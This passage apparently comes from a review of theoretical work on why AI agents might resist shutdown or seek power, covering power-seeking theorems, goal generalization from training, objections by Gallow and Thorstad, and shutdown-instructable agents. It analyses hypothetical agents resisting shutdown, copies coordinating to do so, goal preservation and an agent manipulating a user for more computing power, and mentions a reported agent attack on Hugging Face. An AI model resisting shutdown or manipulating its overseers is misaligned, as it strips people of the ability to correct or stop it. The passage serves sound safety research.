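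A group of agents with small, local goals can have as strong a reason to resist shutdown as one agent with a large goal. Suppose 100 copies share an off switch and each has ten pages of a manual to translate. Resisting takes effort worth 2 and gains each copy 0.9, so a copy that cares only about its own pages won't resist alone. If the copies can split the effort, each contributes only 0.02 for the same gain. If they care about the whole manual, even a single copy has reason to act without a bargain, because it would gain 90 by protecting them all. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests that copies can coordinate within a single task, but it isn't evidence that they would do so to avoid shutdown.

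### Power-seeking without maximization

All of these examples start from a given goal. Another group of theorems concerns what *most* goals would lead an agent to do. The first of these, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), is about perfect maximizers in worlds with finitely many states, where a reward function gives each state a number.

Here, an agent's power in a state means how well it could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other permanent state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

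The main argument works by swapping rewards. Suppose a reward function makes shutdown the best final state, and the agent could instead end up in either of two others. If we swap the rewards for shutdown and one of those states, the agent gets more reward by staying on. The same swap works with the other state, so for every reward function that favours shutdown, at least two favour staying on. Turner and colleagues prove that when agents maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, most rearrangements of any reward function lead them to avoid shutdown in many such worlds.

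Their results cover only optimal agents. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that optimality isn't needed. They use the game Pac-Man, in which the player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, which gives six possible assignments, two for each value of death. The table gives the chance that Pac-Man survives under four ways of choosing:

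| Way of choosing | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Takes the worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Boltzmann-rational, β = 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible survives under four of the six assignments. Survival averages two thirds in every row, because a rule that depends only on utilities treats the three outcomes alike and so picks each a third of the time on average. An agent that picked an outcome at random would survive just as often.

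The general condition is that changing the decision-maker's settings, such as its reward function, can redirect it to different outcomes. Suppose that each setting under which it chooses from a set of outcomes A has *n* rearrangements under which it chooses from a larger set B, and that no two of the original settings share a rearrangement. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. A program that always makes the same move doesn't meet the condition, because no setting changes what it does.

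Competence matters because changing an agent's reward can redirect it only toward outcomes it can reach. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult video game, the early learning algorithm DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so rewards placed elsewhere can't redirect it. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms can reach a sword as well as the key in the first room. It stays in the first room if the key is worth more, and goes for the sword if the two rewards are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will be easier to redirect, and so will seek power more often.

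Among the results on shutdown, this one depends least on exact maximization. It depends much more on the agent looking ahead. If an agent cares only about its next state, shutting down and staying on are equally likely to be best when each leads to one next state with a randomly drawn reward. In the earlier example with four final states, staying on has a three-to-one advantage only for an agent that cares about which final state it reaches. Turner and colleagues have a theorem that holds however heavily the agent discounts the future, but it requires symmetries that few environments have.

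### Goals that fit the training

Developers don't draw goals at random, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning those for which its trained behaviour is already optimal. The paper's example is an agent trained on the game CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. The agent could have learned to reach either the coin or the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

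Suppose the agent then enters a situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. The rewards for the new states didn't affect its training, so we can swap them and the goal will still fit that training. In this model, the agent collects the reward for shutdown once but can return to some other states repeatedly. Say the reward is 8 for shutdown and 3 for another state, which the agent can expect to visit twice after discounting. Shutdown then yields more reward than the other state, 8 to 6. If we swap the two rewards, the other state yields more, 16 to 3.

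If there are *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least 90% when *n* is nine. The argument assumes that no reward is negative, so shutdown never helps the agent avoid something bad. It also assumes that the agent cares enough about the future. With a discount factor of 0.9, a state where the agent can remain counts towards *n* if it is at most 22 steps away. With a factor of 0.5, it counts only if the agent can reach it in one step. Fewer states therefore count when the agent has a short horizon, which matches the result for the translator with only a few pages left.

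### How much a majority of goals can predict

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices and don't guarantee that it will make them. As *The Veto Variable* notes, he does find biases towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later. That paper tries to avoid the objection by deriving an incentive against human override without assuming anything about how goals are distributed, but it concedes that an incentive of unknown size isn't a prediction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes from Gallow's work that one can't show that agents will seek power in a troubling way without saying more about what they want and how they work.

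The size of the bias also depends on how one counts final states. An agent that stays on could reach three of them. If one counts those three as a single state, "still running", the odds are even instead of three to one. The theorems apply to either count and don't determine which is right.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea that most goals favour power, but argues that it may not predict much. In many situations, no reasonable measure of power ranks the agent's options, such as when one might bring money and another political influence. The idea is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, since that option would rank above the rest on any measure.

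In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad disputes Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that every goal that fits the training is equally likely. He imagines coming across an unattended albino snake. You could steal it, kill it or use it to frighten children, but having these other options doesn't make you less likely to walk away. You have learned that stealing is wrong, and you apply that to snakes you have never seen. He argues that today's leading systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino one. A model that has learned to comply with shutdown requests may also comply with one in a new setting.

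Thorstad's objection is strong against the figure of *n*/(*n* + 1). Even CoinRun supports him, because in the new levels the agent pursued one of two simple goals that had always coincided in training, not an arbitrary goal. But CoinRun also shows that a system can generalize sensibly from its training and still pursue the wrong goal. Krakovna and Kramar list the equal-likelihood assumption among those they would like others to relax. Thorstad accepts that more experience of shutdown requests in training might make systems safer, though he doesn't think the theorem shows this.

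He also objects to the informal argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to survive. An agent may have several goals, and survival might help it finish its research but conflict with its respect for what people want. Whether it has reason to survive overall then depends on how it weighs the two. The same question arises for a local maximizer with one goal for its task and another for obeying its operators.

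### A guarantee about behaviour

Carey and Everitt's "shutdown instructable" agent avoids most of these difficulties because it is defined by its behavior rather than its reasons. In their proof, the user asks the agent to shut down whenever she would be better off with it off, and it does. So she never does worse than she would with the agent off, and a further condition ensures that having it off doesn't harm her on average.

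This result weakens only gradually as the agent makes more errors. Suppose the agent ignores a necessary request in 0.1% of all cases, and each time this leaves the user 50 units of utility worse off than shutdown would have. Her expected utility could then fall to −0.05 but no lower. Carey and Everitt add that a definition based on behaviour is easier to test, since it doesn't require access to the agent's internals.

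In exchange, someone has to make sure that the conditions hold. The user must notice every time she needs to intervene, which may take constant supervision. The guarantee applies only to a particular agent and user, and it permits some manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer but also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. The person is better off overall, so she has no reason to ask for a shutdown.

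The table sets out what each of the main results uses and how it fares under the two weaker assumptions.

| Result | Main assumption | If the agent maximizes only approximately | If it maximizes only within a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chess robot resists shutdown | It scores outcomes and expects to score more when running | Holds if the gain exceeds the tolerance | Holds, but the gain is at most the task's remaining value |
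| A fixed reward for shutdown causes manipulation | One scale for futures with and without a press | Thresholds move, and the safe range can disappear | Holds, with thresholds that change as the task proceeds |
| Utility indifference removes the reason to interfere | Exact balance between the two cases | No longer rules out interference | Easier to calculate, but must still be exact |
| The robot in the off-switch game waits | It shares the human's goal and is uncertain about it | Holds if waiting gains more than the tolerance | Holds where that is true of the task |
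| A neutral agent allows shutdown | It gives up nothing to change how long it runs | Holds if resisting loses more than the tolerance | Holds only in tasks where the agent is neutral |
| Ranked objectives keep an agent deferential | The weights outweigh any gain from the task | Explicit bound, useful mainly for one round | Strongest for a single round |
| An agent preserves its goal | It maximizes exactly and judges the future by its present goal | Can fail badly over time if the agent discounts the future | Gives no protection beyond the task |
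| An updateless agent has no wish to rewrite itself | Exact maximization and trust in its later choices | Errors add up in a single decision | Covers only choices that the same utility function scores |
| The Löbian obstacle | The agent acts only on proofs | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| A new world-model leaves a goal undefined | The goal refers to parts of the old model | Unchanged | Arises only for concepts the task uses |
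| Most goals favour staying on | Goals are spread evenly over final outcomes | Holds for many other ways of choosing | Weakens with a shorter horizon |
| A shutdown-instructable agent does no harm on average | The agent obeys and the user is vigilant | Weakens in proportion to disobedience | Holds wherever the conditions do |
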